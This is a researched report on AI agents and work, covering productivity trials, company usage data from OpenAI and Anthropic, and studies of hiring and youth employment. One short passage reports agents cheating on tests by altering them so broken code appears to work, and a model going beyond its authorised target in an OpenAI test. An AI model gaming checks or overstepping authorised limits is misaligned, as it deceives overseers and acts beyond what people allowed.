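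Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse AI being worse at something with AI improving slowly at it. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check, because how easily work can be checked is a matter of degree and skills carry over between easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks. Progress from "clearly below" to "borderline" in a year fits that argument, but METR has too few judgement tasks to establish a trend.

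Results from inside AI companies also fall short of the test scores. OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human intervention. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs a finished model for its users.

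In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared company figures like these with extrapolations of METR's chart. In the company figures, agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolations were 33 and 41 times longer, or roughly nine and six hours.

The gap is real, but an 80% threshold makes it look especially large. In OpenAI's data, success falls gradually as tasks get longer, so an agent that reaches 80% only on very short tasks still finishes almost half of those that take a person two to four hours. The standard also differs, since METR's tasks are self-contained, while an employee may step in because she has changed her mind or forgot to tell the agent something.

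### Developers who were slower with AI

Success rates don't show whether a person gets more done with an agent than without one. To find out, researchers need to compare the same people's work with and without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known comparison. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

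The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Beforehand, they had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

This is consistent with the time horizons of the same period. The people who set METR's human times had never seen the code before, so an agent with a one-hour horizon was compared with newcomers. The programmers in the trial knew their projects very well and could often make a change themselves faster than they could explain it to the AI, wait and read the result. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

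Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, and it published the results in February 2026. Programmers returning from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but both estimates were uncertain enough to be compatible with no effect. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. These were probably the tasks where AI helps most, so the true time saving was likely larger. Some programmers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

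METR has therefore begun to change its methods. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions estimating time savings through automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts, which doesn't require anyone to give up AI. But the estimate would depend on guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI, and the first trial showed that programmers can misjudge this badly.

Another randomised trial tested what people learn while AI does some of their work. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) had 52 programmers use an unfamiliar code library, half of them with an AI assistant. Both groups took about the same time, but the AI group scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for the other group, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. The assistant answered questions in a chat and was not an agent, but the result gives some support to the worry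 of Catalini and colleagues that people who hand over the work become worse at checking it.

### Work that looks finished

An agent's output can pass a test and still be unusable. In a 2025 experiment, METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, but when METR's staff read a sample of the passing work, none of it was ready to add to the project. It typically lacked documentation or adequate tests, or was badly written. In March 2026 METR reported that maintainers of several projects would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. The agents might have fixed many of these faults if they had been given comments and a chance to revise, as human programmers normally are.

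Errors in research can be harder to see. In January 2026 Andrew Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, had Anthropic's Claude Code extend his earlier paper on voting by mail, and the agent produced a complete new paper in about an hour. Graham Straus of UCLA then audited the new paper by doing the work himself. The agent had reproduced the original results and collected new election data almost perfectly, but it had also made mistakes that readers of the paper would have had no reason to suspect. Straus, a specialist, took far longer to find them than the agent had taken to write the paper.

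Agents can also pass a test by cheating, such as by changing the test so that a broken program appears to work. METR uses software and human reviewers to check its results for cheating before it calculates a time horizon. Some models overstep their instructions when a task is too hard. In an OpenAI test of difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI adds to its products, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

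### From a passed test to a job

A success rate matters to an employer mainly in combination with the cost of checking. Suppose a person needs $H$ hours to do a piece of work, an agent succeeds with probability $p$, and someone needs $c$ hours to check the result and does the work by hand if it fails. Handing the work to the agent saves time if $c + (1-p)H < H$, or

$$c < pH$$

Applied to the tests above, this gives the longest check that would still be worthwhile:

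| Work | Hours by hand | Success rate | Longest worthwhile check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software task at the November 2026 horizon | 40 | 50% | 20 hours |
| GDPval assignment, GPT-5.4 | 7 | 83% | 5.8 hours |
| OpenAI research task, October 2026 | 6 | 35% | 2.1 hours |
| Freelance project, best agent of October 2025 | 29 | 2.5% | 43 minutes |

So an agent that fails half the time can still be very useful if its failures are easy to spot. The table counts a failed attempt as worthless, which is too harsh because a person can often repair one. It is also based on the assumption that the check catches every failure, which is too generous.

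A test can come close to settling whether an agent can do a single step without help, such as finding the order number in a customer's message. A shop can run the agent on thousands of old messages, compare its answers with the correct ones and decide whether the error rate is low enough to do without a reviewer. The decision to remove that review also depends on the steps around it, as in the chaining model.

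Testing a whole task is harder, because somebody has to decide what counts as a good result. In GDPval, professionals decide, and an employer can use the same approach with its own cases. A pass shows that an agent can produce the result when a person has written a clear request and gathered the files. Someone who used to spend seven hours on a report may still spend an hour preparing the request and another reading the result. The agent is augmenting that person's work, but it could let a company do the same work with fewer people.

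None of these tests covers a whole job. METR gives three reasons why even an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate every job: employees know far more about their work than the newcomers in its tests, its tasks come mainly from software, and most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score. A refund clerk, for example, remembers that one courier's damage reports are unreliable, notices when the same complaint keeps coming in, and calms a caller who has already been refused twice. An agent might learn to do each of these things, but it would have to do them over months, with customers who don't write clear requests.

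## What has changed inside companies that use agents heavily?

A company's records can show what employees do after a task is finished, when a controlled test would have ended. The most detailed records so far come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both build agents and urge their staff to use them, so they are probably well ahead of other employers in adopting agents. They also sell agents, so they benefit if readers conclude that agents transform work.

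### From chatbot to agent at OpenAI

OpenAI released Codex in April 2025 as a coding agent, and people now also use it to draft documents and analyse data. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured Codex's share of the output tokens generated with Codex and ChatGPT combined. It compared people with personal accounts, people with employer accounts, and OpenAI's own staff. The figures are for the weeks before 11 June 2026.

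| | Personal accounts | Employer accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Active users who had used Codex in the past 28 days | under 1% | 17.3% | nearly all |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

Outside OpenAI, the token shares make the change look bigger than it is. A chatbot usually answers once, while an agent writes plans, commands, code and corrections, so one heavy user can generate more tokens than many light users combined. If nine people each get 1,000 tokens from ChatGPT and a tenth person's agents write 100,000, Codex accounts for 92% of the group's tokens, though the other nine people have never opened it. The pattern is similar among engineers with employer accounts. Codex writes 88.3% of all their tokens, but its share for the average engineer is 26.8%. For lawyers,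 the figures are 17.6% and 1.9%.

Nearly everyone at OpenAI switched to Codex. Engineers did most of their AI work in it by December 2025. The legal and recruiting teams hardly used it in January 2026, but it accounted for about 20% of their tokens by early April and about 75% within another month, while the company was running training sessions. Johnston and colleagues argue that if only the quality of the model mattered, all three groups would use Codex in similar ways. They attribute the differences to factors such as access to files, managers' expectations and ways of reviewing the work. Price may matter too, since OpenAI's staff can use as much as they like.

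OpenAI's staff are also far more likely to run several agents at once. More than 10% of all Codex users ran three or more at some point in a week, but at OpenAI 28.6% ran five or more. The median OpenAI employee had agents working for 2.5 hours on 11 June. For the heaviest 1% of users, agents worked a total of about 71 hours that day, equivalent to three agents running day and night.

### Larger requests and longer outputs

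Johnston and colleagues also estimated how much work people hand over at once. They had a model read the requests of a 0.1% sample of personal accounts and estimate how long an experienced person would need for each task without AI. The share of sampled users who made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The share who made a request of an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

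Nobody timed a person doing any of these tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the company's own summary, describes the thresholds as "directional rather than exact". The measure also rises when people use Codex more often. If one request in 500 is an eight-hour task, someone who sends ten requests a month has a 2% chance of sending at least one, and someone who sends 150 has a 26% chance. The figures describe what people asked for, so they may include many larger requests that agents failed to complete.

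Token output grew even faster. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median number of tokens generated per month rose 13-fold among OpenAI's legal staff, 32-fold in customer support and 56-fold in research. The lawyers didn't necessarily do 13 times as much legal work, because an agent that fails twice before it succeeds generates more tokens than one that succeeds immediately. Someone with unlimited use also has little reason to ask whether a run is worth its price. Token counts therefore show that people delegate more, but they don't measure how much those people or the company benefit.

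### Agent hours and output at Anthropic

On 16 October 2026, Anthropic published *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, in which Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues combined the company's employment files, records of AI use, staff surveys, calendars and hiring scorecards with 17 interviews. They think Anthropic could be an early indicator for the rest of the economy because it has rebuilt so much of its work around AI.

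By August, they found, agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research department the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary. The total includes only agents that employees ran interactively, but it adds each helper agent's time separately. The ratio assumes a 40-hour work week, so six to one means 240 agent hours per employee per week, or between one and two agents running day and night. If employees work 50 hours, the ratio is 4.8 to 1.

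Press accounts differ on when agents first overtook people. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account, gives March 2026 and notes that the March figure also counted agents running without anyone directing them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, gives May. How the hours are counted matters more than the date. Ten helper agents that each spend an hour reading the same files count as ten hours of work, though one person might have read the files once. But an agent can also do in an hour what takes a person a day. The ratio measures how much AI is running, so it can't be converted into a number of jobs.

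Output per person also rose. Engineers made 5.1 times as many commits (saved sets of changes to shared code) as in December 2025, sales staff closed more deals, and lawyers processed more contracts. Anthropic had already reported in June that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into its production software in May, up from a few per cent before the company released Claude Code in February 2025. The State of AI warns against applying that figure to the engineers themselves, since the origin of the code doesn't show whom a company employs or how they spend the day.

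Commits are a weak measure of useful work, because an agent may split a change into more commits or write more code than the job needs. The METR note *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) compared the code one staff member committed each day in January with a model's estimate of the work done that day. The number of lines explained about 46% of the variation in the estimates.

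### Did agents cause the extra output?

Anthropic tripled in size in a year and its revenue rose sharply, so output per person might have risen for reasons other than agents. Wilmers and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of agents by comparing 192 engineers who had adopted them with 74 who had not. They counted an engineer as an adopter from the first month she used agents at least five times. They compared each engineer's output with her own earlier output and removed changes that affected everyone in the same month.

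In an invented example, an engineer goes from 20 changes a month to 60 after adopting agents, while colleagues who haven't adopted them go from 20 to 30. The method attributes 30 of her 40 extra changes to agents, because she would probably have made the other ten anyway. In the real data, adopters added much more code after they started using agents.

Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that engineers didn't adopt agents at random. Someone may start using agents in the month she gets a project with a lot of code to write, in which case the project explains part of the jump. An adopter may also take over coding that a colleague would have done, which raises her output and lowers his without changing the total. Some of the 74 may have used agents up to four times a month and benefited a little, which would bias the estimate in the other direction.

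Quality is harder to judge than quantity. Wilmers and colleagues compared code that agents wrote with code that the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the project. Within 90 days, coworkers were no more likely to delete or reverse the agents' code. Comparing each person's own work rules out the explanation that better engineers use agents more. But the test counts only the faults that someone finds, and people who read less of the code will find fewer. It would also miss extra time spent on reviews, which Chen and Stratton found at other firms. Anthropic concedes that more code doesn't mean better code or better business results, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026).

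### Human attention as the bottleneck

In Anthropic's interactive sessions, Claude spends about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person. By the reasoning behind Amdahl's law, even an agent that worked instantly would shorten such a session by only about a fifth. One employee told the researchers of "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

One would expect long waits when a person runs more agents than she can look after. Suppose an agent works for ten minutes and then needs ten minutes of her attention. With two agents, she can deal with one while the other works, and she gets an hour of agent work out of every hour. With five agents, she needs 50 minutes to get round them all, so each agent works for ten minutes and waits for 40, or 80% of the time. Together, the five agents still do only an hour of work per hour, the same as two.

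The engineer Lorin Hochstein doubts that the waiting is a problem, noting in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A waiting agent uses almost no computing, so it isn't like an expensive factory machine standing idle. The company is short of attention from the person directing the agents, and it gets more from that person only if each minute of attention starts more useful work.

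To show how scarce attention is, Wilmers and colleagues calculated how long people reading 250 words a minute would need to read everything their agents write in a week.

| Department | Hours of reading a week | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

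An engineer who did nothing but read could get through less than a tenth of the text. Much of it doesn't need reading, such as a file that an agent replaces an hour later or code that automatic tests cover. But at this volume, people can't be checking every step. They must be checking final results, as in an AI chain, or a sample, or in some cases nothing.

The share of interactive sessions devoted to managing agents, which the researchers call "meta-work", rose from 10% to 22%. This includes writing instructions for other agents, building dashboards to monitor them and setting one agent to review another's output. Bot Mutiny gives the 22% as a share of employees' time, but the researchers measured it by having a model classify one-line summaries of 2,000 chats. An employee might have many short chats about managing agents and spend most of her day on something else.

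Hochstein links this to research in cognitive systems engineering, the study of how people work with automated machinery. Since the early 1980s, researchers in the field have argued that automation changes people's work instead of simply reducing it. One difference at Anthropic is that agents can't tell which of their requests are urgent. An engineer compared them to children who sound as alarmed about opening a juice box as about a cut finger.

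The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. Some of that comes from the company's growth, but the increase is 16% even among technical staff who manage nobody. The researchers suggest that engineers now do more strategic work, which takes more discussion.

### Where the gains stop

Code is only an intermediate product. Someone has to decide that customers want a feature, check the change, release it and deal with complaints. In a 2026 paper separate from the one on AI chains, Demirer and co-authors found that large productivity gains on individual tasks carry over imperfectly to final output, because later steps done by people remain bottlenecks. Johnston and colleagues cite the finding as a reason to expect that companies will have to redesign their work before they get the full value of agents.

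When agents speed up coding, teams can deliver features only slightly faster, because coding is only part of the work. In a hypothetical team, a feature takes ten days, with four for writing code, three for reviewing and testing it, and three for deciding what to build and releasing it. If agents write the code five times as fast and the other work takes as long as before, the feature takes 6.8 days, so the team delivers it about 1.5 times as fast.

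The example assumes that the number of features stays the same. If the team uses agents to start five times as many, reviewers have five times as many changes to read, so either a queue builds up or they spend a fifth as long on each one. Commits per engineer rise in both cases, but customers may not get more working features. A company can also have agents review the code, as Anthropic has begun to do, but then it relies on the reviewing agents to catch mistakes that the coding agents miss.

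### What people still contribute

The person giving the instructions also limits what agents achieve. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model classified the meaningful decisions in each transcript by who had made them. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

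The model also rated how well each person seemed to understand the task. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions by Claude, while an expert's led to about 12. A session counted as a "verified success" if the model judged that the person had succeeded and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices met this standard in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. Novices at least partly succeeded in 77% of sessions, and the others in 91% or 92%. So most of the benefit comes from knowing a subject reasonably well, and deep expertise adds little.

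Knowing how to program mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. An accountant who has never written Python counts as an expert if she can state exactly which rules a program must enforce.

The comparisons control for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month and the broad occupation, but they may still exaggerate the effect of expertise. The model judged expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected the user, so a person whose session went badly for other reasons might have looked like a novice. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterwards.

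Still, the pattern fits a remark by Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist who worked on the employment report. According to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), he said that Claude can produce a broad overview of research in minutes, but that its value depends on how well the user can evaluate it.

If non-programmers can supervise agents, tasks can move from one job to another. OpenAI found that engineering or coding made up over a quarter of the work its business staff did with Codex. A finance analyst who builds her own reporting tool is doing work that an engineer used to do for her, or that nobody had time for. In the first case the company may need fewer engineers, and in the second it has a tool it would not otherwise have had.

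### Fewer juniors in a company that tripled

Anthropic's records are the clearest sign that agents are affecting who gets hired. Since early 2025, junior people have fallen from 27% to 9% of its technical hires and from 21% to 14% of its technical staff. Postings for junior positions fell especially sharply after December 2025.

These are shares of a fast-growing total. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) points out that Anthropic still hires more technical staff than before. Technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the workforce. If the company had grown from 1,000 to 3,000 employees over that time, its junior technical staff would have grown from 128 to 235. If juniors had kept their 21% share of technical staff, there would have been 353. That is 118 more juniors and, with the same total number of technical staff, 118 fewer experienced people.

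Juniors outside the technical teams have kept their share, at about a quarter of both hires and staff. If juniors were losing ground on the technical teams only because the company had suddenly become famous and could attract experienced applicants more easily, or was growing too quickly to want to train anyone, their share ought to have fallen in other departments too. In an April 2026 survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. By then, teams that used Claude heavily had found that it could take over the code-writing and bug-finding they used to give to juniors. Assessors now put more weight on judgement and autonomy, and less on technical knowledge, in interview scorecards.

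That change is compatible with the finding that expertise makes sessions more successful, because the two studies use "expertise" differently. In the study of sessions, it meant understanding the task well enough to give precise instructions and know what to check. That is close to what Anthropic's hiring managers call judgement. They care less about whether a candidate can carry out the work by hand.

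Hochstein finds the decline in junior hiring unsurprising but depressing, because today's juniors are the only source of future senior engineers. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called the decline "shortsighted" in the Guardian's article of 23 October, according to Bot Mutiny. Each company has a reason to leave the training to others, since engineers it trains can leave for a competitor.

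### The companies' interest in the result

Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, told the Guardian that Anthropic had written its report "from the perspective of a company that wants to sell shares", and noted that no outside auditors had assessed it. Anthropic went public on 19 November, about five weeks after publishing the report, according to Digital Journal's *'We don't want to die'* (2026). Anthropic released charts and totals but not the underlying data, so outsiders can't redo the comparison of adopters and non-adopters. Every researcher on the Codex paper is affiliated with OpenAI, including the two university-based contributors, David Holtz and Prasanna Tambe, who worked on it as paid contractors.

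This interest biases some figures more than others. Investors would like to hear that output per engineer has risen fivefold, and the choice of measure can exaggerate the gain, because commits and agent hours grow quickly and the report has no comparable figure for the value of what engineers produced. The fall in junior hiring is more awkward for a company facing public fear of job losses, although it also advertises how capable Claude is. The finding that people can't keep up with their agents is somewhat more believable because it is bad news for customers who hope for large savings. OpenAI's data on parallel use are consistent with it, since even at OpenAI the median employee's agents run for only a few hours a day.

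### Reorganisation, replacement or both?

Anthropic's product design team used to write short texts for the company's website, including the greetings that users see. In spring 2026 the team handed this work to AI and moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Such moves have become more common. In 2026, employees who had been at Anthropic for at least a year were 50% more likely to change departments in any given month than in 2025. Anthropic is tripling in size, so it has plenty of vacancies for them, but the kettle retailer has a roughly fixed number of refunds to process and might have no other jobs to offer its staff.

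Outside the AI companies, reorganisation has barely started. Johnston and colleagues, like Demirer and colleagues, compare this to the adoption of electricity. Many factory owners at first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and changed nothing else. They took decades to rearrange the floor around small motors on separate machines. About two-thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI run one agent at a time, which resembles replacing only the engine. Johnston and colleagues expect this change to be faster because trying a new workflow costs far less than building a new factory.

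A workplace can also reorganise without cutting hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of Danish workers to official employment records. Most employers in the occupations most exposed to AI had introduced chatbots, and many workers had new tasks, but two years after ChatGPT's launch any effect on earnings or recorded hours was smaller than 2%. The Danish result may not last as agents take over work that chatbots leave to the user.

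At Anthropic, replacement shows up mainly in hires that didn't happen, which a growing payroll can hide. Suppose a company with 100 engineers gets three times as much work and agents double what each engineer can do. It needs to hire 50 more engineers. Without agents, it would have needed to hire 200 to do the same work, so agents replaced 150 jobs if the company would have done all that work anyway. At double the labour cost, it might not have. In an earlier survey by Anthropic (2025), 132 of its engineers and researchers estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise, which means agents replaced nobody for that part. Someone would have done the rest by hand, but the survey can't show whether the same people would have worked longer or Anthropic would have hired more.

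## Have agents reduced hiring or caused layoffs?

Wilmers and colleagues documented that juniors make up a falling share of Anthropic's new technical staff, but this is weak evidence about other employers. Across the economy, young people are finding fewer openings in jobs that AI can do, and companies whose share prices rise when agent use grows have advertised fewer jobs than other companies. Layoff records show little sign that agents have replaced many employees, and agents have not clearly raised unemployment.

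### Openings, layoffs and unemployment

Suppose the kettle retailer has 100 refund clerks and 30 leave in an ordinary year, so it advertises 30 jobs to replace them. If agents take over a fifth of the work, it needs only 80 clerks, so it advertises ten jobs and dismisses nobody. If only five clerks had left that year, it would have had to dismiss 15 to get down to 80. The same amount of automation can therefore cause layoffs at one company and only reduce hiring at another.

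The effect on unemployment depends on what the people who would have had those jobs do instead. US statistics generally count people without work as unemployed only if they have looked for a job in the past four weeks. A graduate who misses out on a clerk's job might take a different one, keep the café job she had as a student or go back to university, and she would not be counted as unemployed in any of these cases.

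Job openings can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, but payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America. Anthropic's Peter McCrory described the labour market since 2022 as one with little hiring and few layoffs, according to 凤凰网. Such a market is hardest on people looking for their first job, and it began before companies had agents. Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026) lists automation, computers and the internet among the forces that have moved jobs between industries, and adds "now maybe AI". Researchers therefore compare workers or companies that AI affects more with those it affects less.

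### Inferring a company's exposure from its share price

Most of these studies measure exposure to AI in general. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, studied agents specifically. Companies don't publish how much they use agents, so the study measured how fast overall agent use was growing and looked for companies whose share prices moved with it.

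The usage data come from OpenRouter, a service through which customers send requests to more than 400 models. It handles about 2% of the tokens used worldwide. OpenRouter records whether a model ended its reply by calling a tool, and Borri and colleagues classify the tokens in those exchanges as agentic.

| Month | Total tokens (trillions) | Agentic tokens (trillions) | Agentic share |
|---|---|---|---|
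| January 2025 | 2.2 | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| May 2025 | 9.9 | 1.5 | 15.4% |
| September 2025 | 21.4 | 1.8 | 8.5% |
| December 2025 | 26.0 | 5.6 | 21.5% |
| April 2026 | 91.2 | 49.2 | 53.9% |
| September 2026 (first 27 days) | 483.3 | 371.1 | 76.8% |

Agentic token use grew about 200-fold in the last year the table covers. As with Codex, agents' share of tokens is larger than their share of requests. In a sample from summer and autumn 2026, agent tasks averaged about 48,000 tokens, compared with about 9,500 for tasks that involved neither agents nor coding.

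For each listed company, Borri and colleagues then estimated

$$r_t = \alpha + \beta F_t + \gamma m_t + \varepsilon_t$$

over the previous 26 weeks. Here $r_t$ is the return on the company's shares in week $t$, $F_t$ is that week's growth in agentic tokens, $m_t$ is the return on the whole stock market and $\varepsilon_t$ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. The company's exposure is $\beta$. Including the market's return keeps a company from looking exposed to agents just because its shares tend to rise when all shares do.

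Consumer durables, a group that includes carmakers, had the highest average exposure, and health companies had the lowest. When agentic tokens grew one standard deviation (about 36 percentage points) faster than usual, health shares returned about half a per cent less than expected from the market's movement.

Borri and colleagues tested the measure against companies' later regulatory filings. Companies that scored one standard deviation above average on it were 1.4 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in the next six months. Only 5.5% of companies did so on average, so more than nine in ten of these exposed companies still didn't mention them.

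With at most 26 weekly observations per company, many estimates must be partly due to chance. Such random errors usually make a real relationship look weaker, so they don't explain the results. A bigger problem is that weekly growth in agentic tokens on open models, which anyone can download, had almost no correlation with growth on closed models such as Claude and GPT. The two should have moved together if a steady spread of agents through the economy drove both.

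### What happened to job advertisements

Lightcast, a data company, collects job advertisements from company websites and job boards. Borri and colleagues matched 34.8 million US advertisements, posted between January 2022 and July 2026, to 1,784 listed companies. They compared each company's average monthly postings over the following months with its average over the previous three.

Companies one standard deviation more exposed to agents had 2.11% lower growth in job postings over six months and 3.20% lower growth over nine, after controlling for industry, size, profitability and recent share performance. The average company posted 334 jobs a month, so 2.11% is about 42 of the 2,006 postings it would make in six months. Exposure to AI in general had no reliable relationship with postings after accounting for exposure to agents.

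A company's share price and its job postings could both respond to something else, such as a plan to cut costs that investors had already noticed. Borri and colleagues therefore fixed each company's exposure as of 26 September 2025, three days before Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, which could work for longer without help. They found no reliable difference between more and less exposed companies in any month from January 2024 until the release. After the release, postings grew more slowly at more exposed companies in every month through June 2026. Over six months, the difference was 4.73% for each standard deviation of exposure.

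In the raw averages, postings six months after the release were down about 6% at the most exposed quarter of companies and up about 1% at the least exposed quarter. By nine months, the most exposed quarter was down only 1% and the least exposed quarter was up 7%, so much of the later relative fall came from less exposed companies advertising more jobs.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of Claude Code 2.0 from anything else that affected these companies differently after September 2025. For example, the US government began a six-week shutdown two days after the release, and some companies depend more on government spending than others, even within an industry. Exposure as of that September also reflects a period when OpenRouter's customers used at most 2 trillion agentic tokens a month, a tiny fraction of what they use now.

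### Which jobs companies stopped advertising

Borri and colleagues grouped each company's job postings by type. The table shows the change in posting growth over the six months after the release for each standard deviation of agentic exposure, controlling for exposure to AI in general.

| Type of posting | Postings of this type | The company's other postings |
|---|---|---|
| Senior title | −0.4% | −4.5% |
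| Six or more years' experience | +1.5% | −4.9% |
| Junior title | −5.0% | −3.7% |
| At most one year's experience | −3.3% | −3.5% |
| Worker expected to use AI tools | −0.2% | −5.2% |

Companies kept advertising for senior people but posted fewer jobs for everyone else. The small differences between beginners and other non-senior workers were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that companies singled out entry-level jobs. People with three years' experience seem to have been affected about as much as people with none.

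The breakdown by occupation fits less well with the idea that agents are doing the work of people who weren't hired. Postings for production and transport jobs, which agents mostly can't do, fell by 2.8% per standard deviation, about as much as those for sales and office jobs. Occupations that other researchers rate as highly exposed to AI did no worse than the rest. Among technology and telecom companies, which one might expect to use agents most, the relationship was small and not statistically significant. Perhaps exposed companies froze all hiring because they expected agents to save them work later. Or the share-price measure may partly reflect something else about these companies.

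Advertisements are also an imperfect measure of hiring. A company can fill ten jobs from one advertisement, or leave the position empty, and many people get jobs that nobody advertised. Postings also don't show how many employees left or were dismissed. The sample leaves out private companies and covers only 18% of Lightcast's postings. Because the study compares companies with each other, it can't measure how many jobs the country lost. If some work moved from exposed companies to their competitors, the exposed companies' postings would fall with no change in the total.

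### Young workers in exposed occupations

Payroll records avoid some of these problems because they count people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025, revised August 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for one in six American workers (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update*, 2026). It compares employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI, separately for each age group. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no such gap.

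The 19% is the gap between employment of these young people and that of less exposed workers, not the share who lost their jobs. If two groups each started with 100 workers and the less exposed group grew to 110, a 19% gap would leave the exposed group at about 89. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers mainly hired fewer young people and did not push more of them out. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mostly to automate tasks. Young people's employment also declined in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers' employment grew in jobs that people learn by practice.

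Most of the gap opened before agents were in wide use. According to the lab's summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the gap was already 15% in July 2025, when agentic tokens were about 8% of OpenRouter's total. Agents could have contributed to the last four percentage points, but chatbots or something other than AI must account for the rest.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused any of the gap. It remained when they excluded technology companies and allowed for rising interest rates and remote work, two common explanations for the slump in junior hiring. But it shrank when they allowed for education, and some occupations had begun to diverge before generative AI arrived. The gap is also larger among ADP's customers than in national surveys.

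A March 2026 Anthropic study looked for the same effect in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate. It rated occupations by how many of their tasks people were doing with Claude at work, giving full weight to automated uses and half weight to the rest. Programmers ranked highest, with 75% of their work covered, followed by customer service representatives. The monthly rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in the most exposed occupations was about 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, a drop that was only just statistically significant. The study found no such decline among workers over 25.

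*Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the French central bank published in October 2026, found that young people in France had received fewer permanent contracts since late 2022. The decline was larger in occupations whose tasks generative AI can most easily do or assist. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the shortfall at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

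The French researchers also found that fewer contracts were ending, and that headcount at companies reporting intensive AI use was not clearly different from headcount at others. Headcount can stay the same if hiring and departures fall equally. A company of 1,000 people that used to hire 100 a year and lose 100 can hire 80 and lose 80 without shrinking, but a young applicant still faces a fifth fewer openings. Some young people who missed out on permanent contracts may also have taken temporary ones, which a count of permanent hires would leave out.

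Remote work makes the French result harder to interpret. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reported that junior hiring in office jobs had fallen 28%, and that the more a job can be done remotely, the easier it is to automate. But remote jobs are also easier to move abroad, and companies may find it harder to train beginners who are never in the office, so these jobs could decline for reasons other than AI.

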